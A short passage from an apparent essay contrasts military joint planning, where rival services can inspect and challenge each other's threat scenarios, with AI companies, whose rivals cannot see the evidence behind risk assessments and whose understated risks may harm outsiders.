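The services also compete for one budget, so the Army has a reason to challenge a scenario that favours the Navy, and the joint process allowed it to see the assumptions. An AI company might want to challenge a rival's risk assessment, but it can't see most of the evidence and may want the same leeway for its own next model. Taxpayers pay for unneeded forces when a service exaggerates a threat, but when a lab understates one, the people harmed may be outsiders who had no say in the release.
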